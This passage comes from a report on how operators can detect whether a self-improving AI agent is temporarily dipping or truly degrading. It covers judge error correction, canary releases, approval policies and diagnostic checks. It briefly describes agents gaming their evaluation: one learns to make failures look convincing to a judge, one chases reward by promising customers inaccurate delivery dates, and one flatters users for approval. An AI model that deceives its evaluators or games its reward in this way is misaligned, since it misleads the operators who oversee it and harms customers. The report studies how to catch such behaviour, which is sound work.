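These errors make a real loss look smaller. On the computer tasks in *VeriCUA*, the image-reading judge accepted 75% of successful attempts and 27.9% of failed ones. An agent with a true success rate of 80% would therefore appear to succeed 65.6% of the time. If its true rate fell to 70%, its apparent rate would fall to 60.9%. The ten-point loss would look like a loss of less than five points, and detecting it would take more than four times as many tasks.

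If we know the judge's error rates, we can correct for them. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives this formula:

corrected success rate = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)

Here *p* is the success rate that the judge reports, *q*₁ is the share of real successes it accepts, and *q*₀ is the share of real failures it rejects. In the example, (0.609 + 0.721 − 1)/(0.721 + 0.75 − 1) gives 0.70, the true rate. The correction recovers the size of the loss, but it also magnifies the noise, so it does not restore the precision. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that corrected figures can become unstable when few cases have been checked by humans, and that no correction fully makes up for a poor judge.

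The judge's error rates may also change as the agent does. Suppose the agent's true success rate falls from 80% to 70% while it learns to make its failures more convincing, so that the judge accepts 44% of them instead of 27.9%. The reported success rate would stay at about 66%, and more data from the same judge would not reveal the loss. Operators therefore need to recheck the judge against human judgments as the agent changes.

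Better design can reduce how often judges accept failures as successes. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports that clearer, non-overlapping criteria and other design changes cut these wrongful acceptances from over 30% to between 1% and 8%. *VeriCUA*'s own system examines the software before deciding what to check. It wrongly accepted 7.7% of failures on phone tasks and 13.9% on computer tasks, but it gave no verdict in about a fifth of cases.

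### What self-improvement breaks

Most of these methods assume that the model stays the same while evidence about it accumulates. A self-improving agent may replace itself first. To compare two versions with success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, each needs about

*N* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

tasks. The 7.85 corresponds to a two-sided 5% test with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The table starts from a success rate of 80% and splits traffic equally between the versions. It compares the shop with a hypothetical product that handles a million tasks a day.

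| Real loss | Tasks per version | Time for the shop | Time for the large product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 290 | 3 weeks | 1 minute |
| 5 points | 1,090 | 11 weeks | 3 minutes |
| 1 point | 25,600 | 5 years | 74 minutes |
| 0.1 points | 2.5 million | 480 years | 5 days |

These are minimum figures, since they assume one planned check and perfect knowledge of the outcomes. If the shop's agent changed every day, each version would handle about 29 conversations, enough for operators to notice a total failure but hardly anything else. Operators of the large product could detect a one-point loss even on a cycle as short as Cursor's five hours, but a loss of 0.1 points would take far longer to detect than any version lasts.

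Losses averaging 0.1 points per version would add up to 3.3 points over a week of 33 versions. A monitor could detect that total by comparing the last version with the reference version, using only about 2,400 tasks from each. Companies with little traffic can also update less often, so that each version lasts long enough to judge.

Another option is to test the whole sequence of versions at once. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) extends Podkopaev and Ramdas's alarm to models that adjust themselves to incoming data without being given the correct answers. Such models can collapse to almost zero accuracy without warning. The alarm tracks the average error across successive versions and compares it with the original model's error. When outcomes are unknown, it uses each version's uncertainty instead. It resets the cutoff for each new version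 using the same set of known answers.

Averaging across versions lets a monitor keep its evidence after each update, but the average may not reflect how well the current version performs. If five versions succeed on 82% of tasks and a sixth, with the same number of tasks, succeeds on 60%, the average is still about 78%. A monitor with a reference rate of 80% and a tolerance of five points would not raise an alarm, although anyone using the sixth version would notice the difference.

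Operators may also want to know whether the learning procedure itself is harmful, and that takes a different kind of evidence. The same procedure can produce a good agent in one run and a bad one in another. For comparing two procedures, Zeng and colleagues use

*N* ≥ 2 × 7.85 × (*τ*² + *σ*²) / *Δ*²

Here *N* is the number of independent runs of each procedure, *Δ* is the difference to detect, *σ* measures the noise in testing one agent, and *τ* measures how much the agents from separate runs really differ. More test tasks reduce *σ* but not *τ*. On a benchmark of command-line tasks, detecting a difference of 3.4 points took 23 runs of each procedure, and detecting 1.2 points took 181. A company usually has only one live agent, which amounts to a single run, so it can learn that this agent got worse but not whether the procedure usually makes agents worse.

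Removing the noise by repeating a benchmark also takes many runs. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 attempts by coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a checked set of software problems. An unchanged agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they chose. A company that tests each version only once could easily mistake that variation for a loss.

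The agent can also influence the evidence about itself. Suppose the shop's agent answers simple questions so clearly that customers stop asking them again. The remaining conversations are harder, so the agent's improvement lowers its success rate. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) argues that most guarantees for learning systems assume that the data and the evaluator are independent of the learner. That assumption is false here, so a test's stated error rate may no longer hold, though the test won't necessarily fail.

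Sengupta's system is meant to accept a change only when an anytime-valid test supports it, and each decision uses part of a fixed error budget. In the coding experiments, however, he omitted the test for changes to the harness because it took too long.

### From detecting a loss to predicting recovery

A good monitor can show that the live agent is worse than the reference version by more than the operators agreed to accept, but not whether a later version will recover the loss.

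*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) proves a related limit using two imaginary agents. Both start by solving one of four tasks, make the same change and then solve two. Every test so far gives identical results for both. One agent's next change lets it solve a third task, but the other never improves again. No analysis of the first step could tell them apart, because they differ in how they will respond to later changes.

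The proof concerns agents that have just improved, and it allows updates to have any effect, though real agents may be more predictable. The same reasoning applies to two agents that have just become worse. If their results so far are identical and only one will recover, more tests of their current performance can't identify which. An operator would need other evidence, such as what changed in each agent, which tasks it now does worse and how similar changes turned out before.

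## What can a staged release catch, and what slips through?

To measure how much worse a new version performs than the reference version, operators have to run both at the same time on the same kind of work. Software companies already do this when they give an update to a few users, compare the results, and expand the release only if nothing seems wrong. This catches sudden faults before they reach many people. It works less well when the new version is still learning, and it can let through a long series of small losses.

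### Shadow runs, canaries and ramps

In a *shadow run*, the new version receives copies of live requests, but users see only the old version's answers. Operators can check whether the new version crashes, misuses its tools or responds too slowly.

Shadow runs suit agents less well than ordinary software. Suppose the online shop's new agent asks for an order number where the old one looks it up. The customer is talking to the old agent, so nobody answers the new agent's question, and the rest of the copied conversation no longer matches what the new agent said. The operators also have to give the shadow agent simulated tools, or it would issue real refunds. Customers never see the shadow agent's answers, so an agent that learns from their reactions gets none to learn from during the run.

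A *canary release* sends a small share of traffic to the new version and the rest to the old one. Operators watch the main measure, such as the share of conversations resolved, and *guardrail metrics*, which must not worsen beyond a set limit even if the main measure improves. The shop might use the cost of mistaken refunds as a guardrail.

A *gradual ramp* raises the new version's share of traffic in steps, perhaps from 1% to 5%, 25% and then 100%, with a check at each step. Suppose a faulty version fails in an extra 30% of conversations. At 5% of the shop's traffic, that would mean three extra failures a week, compared with sixty at full release. But 5% of the shop's traffic is only ten conversations a week, too few to reveal anything short of near-total failure, so a small product has to either expose more customers or wait longer for an answer.

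### Why the control group runs at the same time

Suppose the shop's agent resolved 80% of conversations last week. This week the new version, running as a canary, resolves 72%, and the old version, serving other customers, resolves 74%. The new version accounts for two points of the eight-point fall. The other six come from something that affected both versions, such as a renamed field in the order system.

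This works only if the company assigns customers to the two versions at random. If the canary went to volunteers, or to one country, differences between the two groups of customers might explain the gap.

Giving everyone the old version one week and the new one the next is a poor way to compare them. Li, Wang and Wang (2025) point out in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* that demand changes over time, and that a purchase made under one version may result from a recommendation made by the other. An agent that learns adds another problem, because it carries what it learned in one week into the next.

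A simultaneous control doesn't remove every effect of world drift. A change that harms only the new version, as in the permission-checking experiment, still shows up as a gap between the versions. Operators need to see that gap because a rollback would close it.

### Netflix's canary tests

*Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) describes how Netflix checks new versions of its viewing apps. A randomly chosen group of users gets the new version, and a control group gets the existing one.

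Developers who used Netflix's earlier tool, Kayenta, repeatedly checked the results of tests that were valid only for a single check. To measure the effect, Lindon and colleagues simulated 100 comparisons between two identical versions and tested after every new pair of results, up to 5,000 pairs. Two standard tests raised false alarms in 64 and 57 of the comparisons. The replacement, an anytime-valid test, raised none. False alarms make developers look for faults that don't exist, and after enough of them, developers stop trusting the test.

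The new method also compares more than averages. Netflix tracks *play delay*, the time between pressing play and the start of the video. In a made-up example, the old version starts every video in 2 seconds, while the new one starts 95% of videos in 1.6 seconds and the rest in 9.6 seconds. Both average 2 seconds, but one video in twenty takes almost five times as long to start with the new version. Lindon and colleagues argue that such delays matter most for people with slow connections, who are already closer to giving up on the service.

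The test therefore looks at every possible waiting time. Let *F*(*x*) be the share of videos that start within *x* seconds. The new version is acceptable if

*F*_new(*x*) ≥ *F*_old(*x*) for every *x*

In the example, all the old version's videos start within three seconds, but only 95% of the new version's do, so the new version fails. Developers don't have to agree on how harmful a given delay is, only that a longer one is never better. An agent's operators could apply the same rule to the cost of its mistakes or the time customers spend getting an answer.

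In one real canary test at Netflix, the new version increased play delay, and the alarm went off after about 65 seconds. At 100 seconds, Netflix could estimate that the median delay had risen by 11 to 255 milliseconds and the 75th percentile by 51 to 635 milliseconds.

In the other case, a bug stopped videos from playing on several devices. A video that never starts has no play delay, so that measure couldn't reveal the bug. Netflix also records each successful start, and the test compared the time between successive starts in the two groups. The gaps were longer with the new version, and the alarm went off after 11 seconds. The older tests would have taken half an hour or more to catch either fault. Composer's broken tool calls hid failures from its reward in a similar way.

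A canary test also has to end when nothing is wrong. Developers choose a tolerance, and the test stops once it has shown that any difference is smaller. Suppose they accept a difference of up to ten percentage points in the share of videos started by any given time. By the study's formula, at the 5% level, the test must finish within about 13,000 results from each version. Netflix can collect that many quickly, but the shop would need two and a half years. Lindon, Ham and colleagues at Netflix later halved the number of results needed, on average, by adjusting for how each device had performed before the test (*Anytime-Valid Inference in Linear Models and Regression-Adjusted Causal Inference*, 2024).

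Both of Netflix's faults were visible almost immediately. A canary lasting a few minutes would have missed Claude Code's reasoning bug, which affected only sessions idle for more than an hour.

### When the new version is still learning

Unlike Netflix's app, a self-improving agent changes during its test, and a smaller canary slows its learning. Suppose the shop's new agent needs 1,000 conversations to learn which questions are worth asking. It would finish in five weeks with all the traffic, but with 5% it would need almost two years, and its exploratory dip would look permanent.

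A small canary can also miss damage that builds up slowly. If the agent is gradually filling its memory with wrong notes, it will do so twenty times more slowly on 5% of the traffic. The test may end before the notes affect the agent's performance, and the problem will then appear only after full release. The simulated agent that learned to grant refunds also showed no early sign of trouble.

The comparison is also unfair if the control agent keeps learning from the other 95% of traffic. *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) discusses a remedy that splits traffic into three parts. Two equal groups test the new and old learning methods, each using only its own data, while everyone else stays on the old method and is left out of the comparison. At the shop, each test group might get 5%. The two agents would then have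 about as much data as each other, but both would learn slowly, and the result might not hold for an agent with full traffic.

### How shared memory favours the wrong version

If both versions learn from the same data, each affects the other's results. Brennan and colleagues call this *symbiosis bias* and found signs of it in a large recommendation system. In a quarter of the countries in the test, the system promoted recently published content. People in some of the other countries also began to view more of it, although their algorithm had not changed. The increase was larger in countries whose tastes overlapped more with the first group's, which suggests that data from the first group had changed recommendations elsewhere. The researchers note that this before-and-after comparison isn't rigorous proof.

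They also simulated 100 users choosing among 1,000 items. In the worst cases, sharing data made an algorithm's recommendations seem almost ten times as successful as they would have been if everyone had used that algorithm. Separating the data reduced this bias but could introduce one in the opposite direction, because each algorithm had less data to learn from.

This bias can reverse the result of a test. For example, two support agents might share a memory of which answers worked. One sometimes tries unusual answers, which lowers its success rate. The other always gives the answer with the best record so far. It benefits from the first agent's discoveries without making the failed attempts, so it wins the test. Once it handles all the traffic, neither agent is trying anything new, and it may settle on a mediocre answer for good.

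Li and colleagues proved that this happens in a standard model of learning, where an algorithm repeatedly chooses among options whose average rewards it doesn't know. An algorithm's *regret* is the total reward it loses by not always choosing the best option. If an algorithm never explores, its expected regret grows in proportion to the number of decisions, because it may get stuck on an inferior option. But when it shares data with an algorithm that does explore, its expected regret never exceeds a fixed amount, however long the test runs. The exploring algorithm's regret keeps growing, so it does worse in the test even though it would do better alone.

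The test ranks the two algorithms correctly if the worse one is worse because it explores too much, so the danger is only that the test will undervalue useful exploration. When agents share a memory, a canary can make that exploration look like a plain loss, and operators may roll back the agent that was producing the lessons.

Li and colleagues suggest checking during the ramp whether overall performance falls as the apparent winner gets more traffic. If it does, the ranking is probably wrong. In a hypothetical case, the agent that doesn't explore resolves 82% of its conversations and the explorer 78%, so with equal traffic they average 80%. The operators then give the apparent winner 90% of the traffic. If 82% were its true rate, the average would rise to nearly 82%. If the average falls to 77% instead, the winner was probably depending on the other agent's exploration. The two stages happen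 at different times, so operators would first have to rule out world drift.

A frozen reference version avoids this problem, provided the operators freeze its memory too, but its knowledge will go out of date. If the shop changes its refund policy, the reference version will keep quoting the old one, and the learning agent will look better by comparison. That advantage is real, since a rollback would bring back the outdated answers, but it doesn't show that the agent's other changes were good.

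Even a clean comparison may not describe the agent now in use. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, report on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. They note that the system being tested often changes during a long experiment, and that algorithms can change through the data they collect even when nobody is working on them. The result then reflects the whole sequence of versions, and it remains an open problem how to isolate the effect of the final version or of any single change.

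### Users learn too

People may react to a change differently on the first day than in the fourth week. Their response may start strong and then fade (a *novelty effect*) or grow as they get used to the change (a *primacy effect*).

*Novelty and Primacy* (Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) describes a test on Microsoft's msn.com homepage that replaced a button for Outlook.com with one that opened the Mail app. Clicks rose by 28% on that button and by 27% on the one next to it. The increase then shrank rapidly each day. The researchers believe that people were clicking in confusion, first on the button they knew and then on its neighbour, until they learned that it had changed. Microsoft stopped the test early to avoid annoying more users.

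*Automatic Detection and Diagnosis of Biased Online Experiments* (2018) uses notifications as an example of a novelty effect, since people may answer them eagerly at first and later ignore them or switch them off. Big changes are especially prone to novelty effects because users explore them in the first few days. But some tests that start on a weekend show a similar pattern, and the paper's method can't tell the two apart.

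A primacy effect could easily be mistaken for an exploratory dip. If customers struggle with a new support agent at first and then learn how to phrase their questions, the success rate falls and recovers without any change in the agent.

Operators can separate the effect of customers' experience from changes in the agent itself by releasing the new version to different groups at different times, an approach that Sadeghi and colleagues review. Suppose that in week three, customers who have used the new agent since week one succeed 80% of the time, while first-time users succeed 76%. Both groups are using the same agent in the same week, so the four-point gap comes from the customers' experience, unless the agent keeps notes on individual customers.

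The same design could also show whether the agent itself is learning. If first-time users do five points worse than the control group in week one, and a different group of first-time users does only two points worse in week three, the agent has probably improved by three points. Familiarity can't explain the gain, because both groups of first-time users were new to the agent.

This takes many users and a more complicated release system. Sadeghi and colleagues propose a simpler method that tracks how the gap between the new and old versions changes over time. It needs no extra groups and is better at detecting learning effects, but a seasonal effect can look like learning if it affects one version more than the other.

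It isn't clear how often any of this leads to a wrong decision. The experts at the workshop mostly agreed that novelty effects are common but disagreed about whether they usually matter. One platform ignores the first few days of data, while some participants thought novelty would rarely change the outcome.

### Harm and benefit that arrive after the test

Most online experiments last two weeks or less, but some effects take months to appear. Sigerson and colleagues report that early results usually point in the right direction. Netflix examined 200 tests and found that 95% would have led to the same decision after two weeks as after two months. Microsoft found no experiment in which a statistically significant result later became significant in the opposite direction.

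The workshop's experts identified some exceptions. Reversals are more likely when a platform changes how it judges content quality, as in these three cases.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed quality signals, such as clickbait detection, for some users | Most measures of activity higher after one month | Overall activity lower after two years |
| YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time higher than in the control group after three months |
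| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Time spent fell at first | Time spent higher after a year |

In the last two cases, measurements showed a dip for real users that later became a gain, although neither product was improving itself. A two-week test would have counted against both changes. The first case resembles OpenAI's flattering update, where short-term approval was a poor guide to whether the product served people well.

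A drop in quality can raise measures of use. When Bing deliberately made its search results less relevant, people put more effort into rewording their searches, but they gradually came back less often. Sadeghi and colleagues mention a bug that showed users a blank page, and page views rose sharply as people kept reloading it.

The 95% figure is only limited reassurance when an agent shows a large early loss, because teams usually end an experiment quickly when its effect is very large, leaving little evidence about how such losses develop. The experts also said that systematic public evidence on how effects change over time is scarce. And a long test outlasts the version it began with. At one version every five hours, Cursor could ship about 290 versions of Composer in two months.

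### How acceptable updates add up

Most companies wouldn't block an update over a tiny measured loss, because noise would then block many good updates too. Instead, they set a *non-inferiority margin*, the largest loss they will accept. With a one-point margin, twenty updates that each lose 0.8 points can all pass, for a total loss of 16 points.

This can happen when developers compare each update only with the previous version. If the company had kept comparing updates with the first version, the second update would have shown a total loss of 1.6 points and failed.

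Comparing every update with the first version has a different weakness. Suppose the agent starts at 80%, improves to 90%, and then loses 0.8 points per update. Each update passes as long as the agent stays above 79%, so most of the ten-point gain can disappear. A company can prevent both kinds of decline by comparing each candidate with every version it has approved. The table assumes that the company can measure success rates exactly.

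| Comparison | Twenty losses of 0.8 points, starting at 80% | The same losses after a rise from 80% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Latest version | All pass; the agent ends at 64% | All pass; the agent ends at 74% |
| First version | One passes; the agent ends at 79.2% | Thirteen pass; the agent ends at 79.6% |
| Every approved version | One passes; the agent ends at 79.2% | One passes; the agent ends at 89.2% |

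In practice, measurements are noisy, so the outcome depends on whether a test has to find a loss or rule one out. If a company approves an update unless the test finds a statistically significant loss, then with 1,000 tasks per version, an update that loses 0.8 points would pass about 88% of the time. It is much safer to approve an update only if the test shows that any loss is smaller than the margin, but an update that changes nothing would then need about 20,000 tasks per version to have an 80% chance of passing. The shop couldn't collect that many in three years.

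### Four ways to approve an update

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied this kind of decline in simulations. They call it *bio-creep*, a term from drug research for the gradual fall in standards that can occur when each new drug only has to be about as good as the last one accepted.

The simulated software diagnoses a disease. Its *sensitivity* is the share of sick patients it correctly identifies, and its *specificity* is the share of healthy patients it correctly clears. A new model is acceptable if neither figure is more than five percentage points below the old model's and at least one is higher. The simulation compares two simple policies with two that limit the number of errors over time.

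- *Baseline* tests each candidate against the first approved model.
- *Reset* tests each candidate against the latest approved model.
- *BAC* (bad approval count) requires a candidate to be acceptable compared with every model approved so far. It also limits the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 in any 15 rounds. Spread evenly, that allows an error rate of about 1% for each candidate, compared with 5% under the simple policies.
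- *BABR* (bad approval and benchmark ratios) makes the same comparisons, but allows more risk after it confirms that a model is better than the best one so far.

The simulations used several patterns of updates. In the first, each candidate was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated. Each candidate was acceptable compared with the latest model, but every two updates made both measures worse. In the second, the candidates improved for 15 rounds and then alternated between ten rounds of decline and ten of improvement. In the third, every candidate was truly better than the latest approved model, by about four points. The table gives average sensitivity over 50 runs, and specificity results were similar.

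| Policy | Steady decline, final model | Rise and fall, final model | Real improvements, average over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the first model | 78.8% | 69.7% | 68.2% |
| Accept everything | No better than chance | 71.1% | 79.0% |
| Baseline | 77.9% | 74.9% | 77.9% |
| Reset | 71.5% | 80.1% | 77.1% |
| BAC | 77.8% | 79.9% | 75.3% |
| BABR | 77.7% | 79.9% | 75.7% |

*Reset* lost about seven points under steady decline, even though it tested every update. *Baseline* prevented that loss but did badly when the candidates' quality rose and fell. Almost any later model could beat the weak first one, so *Baseline* approved about 42 updates, many of which made the agent worse.

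*BAC* and *BABR* avoided both problems but took longer to approve updates. When every update was a real improvement, this delay made their average sensitivity one to two points lower than under *Reset*. By the end, all the policies that allowed updates had reached a sensitivity of about 80%.

Feng and colleagues designed the steady decline to produce bio-creep, but *Reset* did slightly better than the policies with error control when the candidates rose and fell. The risk therefore depends on the kind of updates an agent produces. A loop that trades one skill for another, or accepts small losses to lower running costs, could produce a steady decline without anyone intending it.

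Requiring real improvement at every step would also stop the creep. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (2025), the source of the SGM error budget described earlier, sets that requirement. But the method rejects changes that make the system cheaper while keeping performance the same, unless its goal includes cost. Its short experiments didn't test whether the error limit holds over a long series of changes. The requirement also gives no protection if improvement is measured on the wrong tasks, as Meta-Harness's validation test showed.

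The policies with a margin all rule out exploratory dips deeper than that margin. A developer who follows one has to keep a version in such a dip away from live users until it recovers, for example by training it in a sandbox.

### When the population changes

These policies rely on past results as a guide to future ones. Feng and colleagues also simulated conditions that shifted so much that the better of two models kept changing. *BAC* then approved models that looked good only at the time. Its final sensitivity was 63%, compared with 77% for the first model left unchanged.

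Keeping the first model isn't safe either. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) showed this with real records. On data from more than 40,000 intensive-care patients over about ten years, a model that predicted deaths in hospital and never changed got worse. Its average loss, a measure of its errors, rose from 0.08 to 0.10. In another test, the average error of a model that predicted star ratings from Yelp reviews grew from 0.85 to 1.15 stars in ten years.

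Feng's solution is to run several approval strategies side by side and give more weight to those with lower losses. One strategy accepts every update immediately, another repeatedly tests updates, and a third makes no predictions at all. After each round, the method multiplies a strategy's weight by e^(−*λL*), where *L* is the strategy's latest loss and *λ* sets how fast the weights change. Suppose *λ* is 1.6, about the average in Feng's simulations, and two strategies start with equal weight. If one has a loss of 0.1 in every round and the other 0.3, the better one's share of their combined weight rises to 58% after one round and 96% after ten.

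The system can also decline to make a prediction, for a fixed penalty. A support agent could do this by passing the conversation to a person. Feng proves that, with suitable settings, the average loss stays below that penalty plus a chosen margin even if many of the updates are bad, because the system declines more often.

In four simulated settings, the version that chose among twelve strategies did at least as well as the best single strategy. It declined less and less often when the data were stable, and more often when the data shifted every time a standard test approved an update. With the hospital records, it learned to accept updates quickly and kept the average loss at about 0.08. Accepting every update would have lowered the loss slightly, to 0.075, but nobody could have known in advance that this was safe.

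The guarantee covers the average over the whole period, so some rounds can be much worse. It also requires that conditions change by no more than a known amount between rounds and that every round have a sample of cases with known outcomes. Feng tested the method on past records, which already included outcomes, but a company running a support agent would have to keep collecting them.

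## Which signs separate a passing dip from lasting decline?

Once a canary release confirms that the live agent is doing worse than its reference version, the operators need to find the cause. Running five checks in order can help them find it. Researchers have tried some of these checks on other kinds of models, but nobody appears to have tested the whole sequence on a deployed agent.

### Switch off the experiments

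Operators first copy the current agent and freeze the copy so that it can't retrain or add to its memory. They set the copy to always take the action it ranks highest. Then they run the copy and the reference version on a *probe set*, a fixed set of tasks that no version learns from.

If the copy matches the reference version, the agent has probably kept its abilities, and its experiments are causing the drop in live performance. If the copy does worse, the cause is something the agent has learned or stored.

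A low score doesn't prove that the loss will last. When the experiment is a whole new version, that version may just need more training. A network in the middle of a stability gap would also fail this check. Operators can learn more by briefly retraining the copy on old tasks. If its score recovers quickly, as in the experiments on spurious forgetting, the copy still had the knowledge.

### Give the reference version the same new tasks

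The operators next run the reference version on this week's work. If its success rate has fallen too, the world has changed.

Such changes can substantially lower an agent's performance even when its model stays the same. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 language models on 201 tasks that required outside tools, then altered the tools in ways seen among real developers. GPT-5.4's performance fell by 13.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's by 14.4%. Adding or modifying tools hurt performance seriously, while removing redundant ones made almost no difference. Real tools change often. In 515 published tool packages, developers had modified or dropped 54.6% of the original tools by the latest version.

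*Efficient Hyperparameter Search for Non-Stationary Model Training* (Isik, Fahrbach and colleagues, 2025) shows why a reference version helps. The researchers trained five models to predict ad clicks, using the same 24 days of data in order. Each model's error varied far more over time than it differed from the other models' errors. But the errors rose and fell together, because some periods were harder for every model. When the researchers subtracted one model's error from the others', most of the variation over time disappeared.

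### Find which tasks got worse

If the agent is experimenting with refund requests and its performance has dropped only on those requests, exploration is a likely cause. A drop on tasks outside the experiment is more worrying because it resembles how other agents forgot tasks outside their current block of training.

Breaking down the results also shows whether hard requests have become more common. Isik and colleagues sorted their advertising data into 15,000 clusters and found that some were almost empty until the last few days. They predicted each model's performance on each group of similar clusters, then combined the predictions according to the final mix of clusters. This method identified the best models with about 10% less data than a single overall prediction needed.

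Examining many types of task raises the risk of a false alarm, just as repeated checking does. Operators should therefore choose which types to examine before looking at the results, or require stronger evidence of decline in each.

### Compare the reward with other measures

If the agent's reward falls along with the probe-set results and guardrail metrics, the agent is trying things that don't work, and training discourages them. If the reward rises while the other measures fall, training is making the agent worse, as when Cursor's model learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits.

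A rising reward while other measures worsen is probably the best single sign of lasting decline, because it explains why the loss won't reverse by itself. It is also a bad sign if the reward stays flat while guardrail measures worsen, since nothing in the training pushes the agent to recover. But the other measures have to be independent of the reward, unlike the user ratings in OpenAI's A/B test.

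### Compare the curve with a forecast

Before a trial begins, the operators should write down how deep they expect the dip to be and when they expect it to start shrinking and end. Without a written forecast, they can later explain almost any performance curve as a dip that needs a little more time.

In *Scaling with Collapse*, Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a forecast of this kind to find a fault in a language model's training. They had noticed that models of different sizes follow nearly the same error curve if certain training settings match and each model's errors are divided by its final error. A small model's finished run can therefore show what a larger model's run should look like.

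One of their larger models, with 1.8 billion parameters, seemed to be training normally until its error rose after 90% of the run. When the researchers compared it with a 500-million-parameter model, they found that the larger model had left the expected path at about 60%. The job had restarted on a different set of processors at that point, which exposed a numerical fault in the code. They fixed the fault and restarted from before the divergence, and the new run followed the forecast closely.

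An agent's operators could test a change in a sandbox and use the resulting dip in performance to predict the live one. But real customers may react differently from simulated ones, so the live dip might be deeper or longer even if nothing is wrong.

### Reading the results together

| Check | Fits a passing dip | Fits another explanation | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test a frozen copy with experiments off | It matches the reference version | It does worse, so the loss is in what it has learned | Inference, untested |
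| Run the reference version on new tasks | It does as well as before | It has fallen too, so the world has changed | Tested on models that predict clicks |
| Break results down by task type | Only tasks under experiment are worse | Other tasks are worse too | Inference; researchers have tested only the grouped predictions |
| Compare the reward with other measures | They fall and recover together | The reward rises while the others fall | Inference from known reward hacks |
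| Compare the curve with a forecast | It stays within the forecast | It falls further or stops recovering | Tested on language-model training |

Suppose an online shop receives 20,000 support conversations a week. It randomly assigns half to the reference version and half to a self-improving agent, which is trying a new approach on half of its refund requests. The reference version resolved 80% of its conversations before the trial. In week three, it resolves 78% and the agent resolves 74%.

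A frozen copy of the agent, with experiments turned off, solves 79% of 2,000 probe tasks, and the reference version solves 80%. If their results differ on one task in ten, the standard error of the gap is 0.7 points, so the one-point gap could be due to chance. Most of the loss seen in live use has disappeared, which suggests that the experiments caused it.

The reference version fell from 80% to 78%, which shows that the week's work was harder. The harder work accounts for two points of the agent's six-point fall, and the other four are a regression. The breakdown by type shows where those four points come from.

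| Type of request | Share of conversations | Reference version | Agent | Effect on the agent's overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds | 20% | 70% | 55% | −3 points |
| Delivery | 50% | 80% | 78% | −1 point |
| Products | 30% | 80% | 80% | None |

The agent resolves 70% of refund requests with its usual approach and 40% when it experiments, so the whole refund loss comes from the experiments. But the agent isn't experimenting with delivery questions. With 5,000 of these for each version, a two-point gap is about 2.5 standard errors, which is unlikely to be chance even after allowing for three comparisons.

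The agent's reward comes from customers' ratings. Its ratings for refunds have fallen along with its success rate. Its ratings for delivery have risen because it has learned to promise early dates, which customers like, but the share of promised dates that turn out to be wrong has gone from 4% to 7%.

Before the trial, the operators forecast that the refund gap would be at most 15 points in week three and eight in week five, and would close by week eight. It is now exactly 15 points, so they can let the refund experiment continue to the next checkpoint. They should correct the delivery problem immediately, because the reward will keep making it worse. The agent has an apparent exploratory dip in refunds and real degradation in deliveries, and the four-point average doesn't distinguish between them.

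### How well do early results predict later ones?

A recovery forecast is useful only if the first few weeks help predict later ones. Machine-learning researchers have studied a similar problem because they train many candidate models and want to save computing time by stopping the weak ones early.

*Successive halving*, a common method, trains every candidate briefly, drops the worse half, trains the survivors further and repeats. The survey *Learning Curves for Decision Making in Supervised Machine Learning* (2022) explains that methods of this kind use only each candidate's latest result and ignore the shape of its learning curve. They can therefore drop a candidate that is in a temporary dip at a checkpoint. *Learning-curve extrapolation* tries to avoid this by fitting a formula to the results so far and predicting where the curve will end.

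*The Unreasonable Effectiveness Of Early Discarding After One Epoch* (Egele, Mohr and colleagues, 2024) compared these methods with a much simpler rule on 17 tasks. Each search covered 200 small neural networks, which could train for up to 100 passes through the data. The rule was to train every network for one pass, fully train the three that looked best, and keep the best of those. This took 500 passes, compared with 20,000 for training every network fully.

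The simple rule often chose a network about as good as the one chosen after full training, but on several tasks its choice was significantly worse. Successive halving and extrapolation added little. The extrapolation methods also seemed overconfident, since requiring 95% certainty instead of 50% before dropping a network barely changed how much training they used.

Early judgments are harder for an agent's operators than these results suggest. On some tasks, about 80% of the networks did worse than a rule that always gives the same answer, and many of them could be identified after one pass. Operators usually have to judge a version that works reasonably well but is a few points behind.

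The best networks' scores also fluctuated much less than those of the worst networks. Erratic results might therefore be a warning sign in agents too, though nobody seems to have tested this.

The models that Isik and colleagues studied are closer to a live agent, because they keep learning as conditions change. The researchers measured how much worse their three early picks were than the three best models. After less than 16% of the training, their better forecasting methods kept this gap within 0.1%, which is about the variation caused by random differences in a model's starting weights. In an industrial advertising system with roughly 100 times as much data, a simpler method cut the computing needed for the search by up to half while keeping the gap very small.

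Under this measure, a search loses little by dropping the eventual winner if the runner-up is nearly as good. A company with one live agent may have no runner-up, in which case rolling back an agent that would have improved by four points loses the full four points.

### When the early leader loses

Early stopping is less reliable when learning curves cross. In *LCDB 1.1*, Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025) collected curves showing how the errors of standard learning methods change with more training data. They picked one group of five methods whose curves rarely crossed and another whose curves often did. Successive halving, which repeatedly drops the methods doing worst so far, almost always chose the best method or the runner-up in the first group, but did so less often in the second.

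Their database gives a rough idea of how often performance gets worse and then recovers. On 72 carefully chosen datasets, 4.4% of curves got worse and then improved. By another measure, 7.1% got worse and had not recovered by the end. Declines without recovery were therefore more common, but these figures are a poor guide to agents for several reasons.

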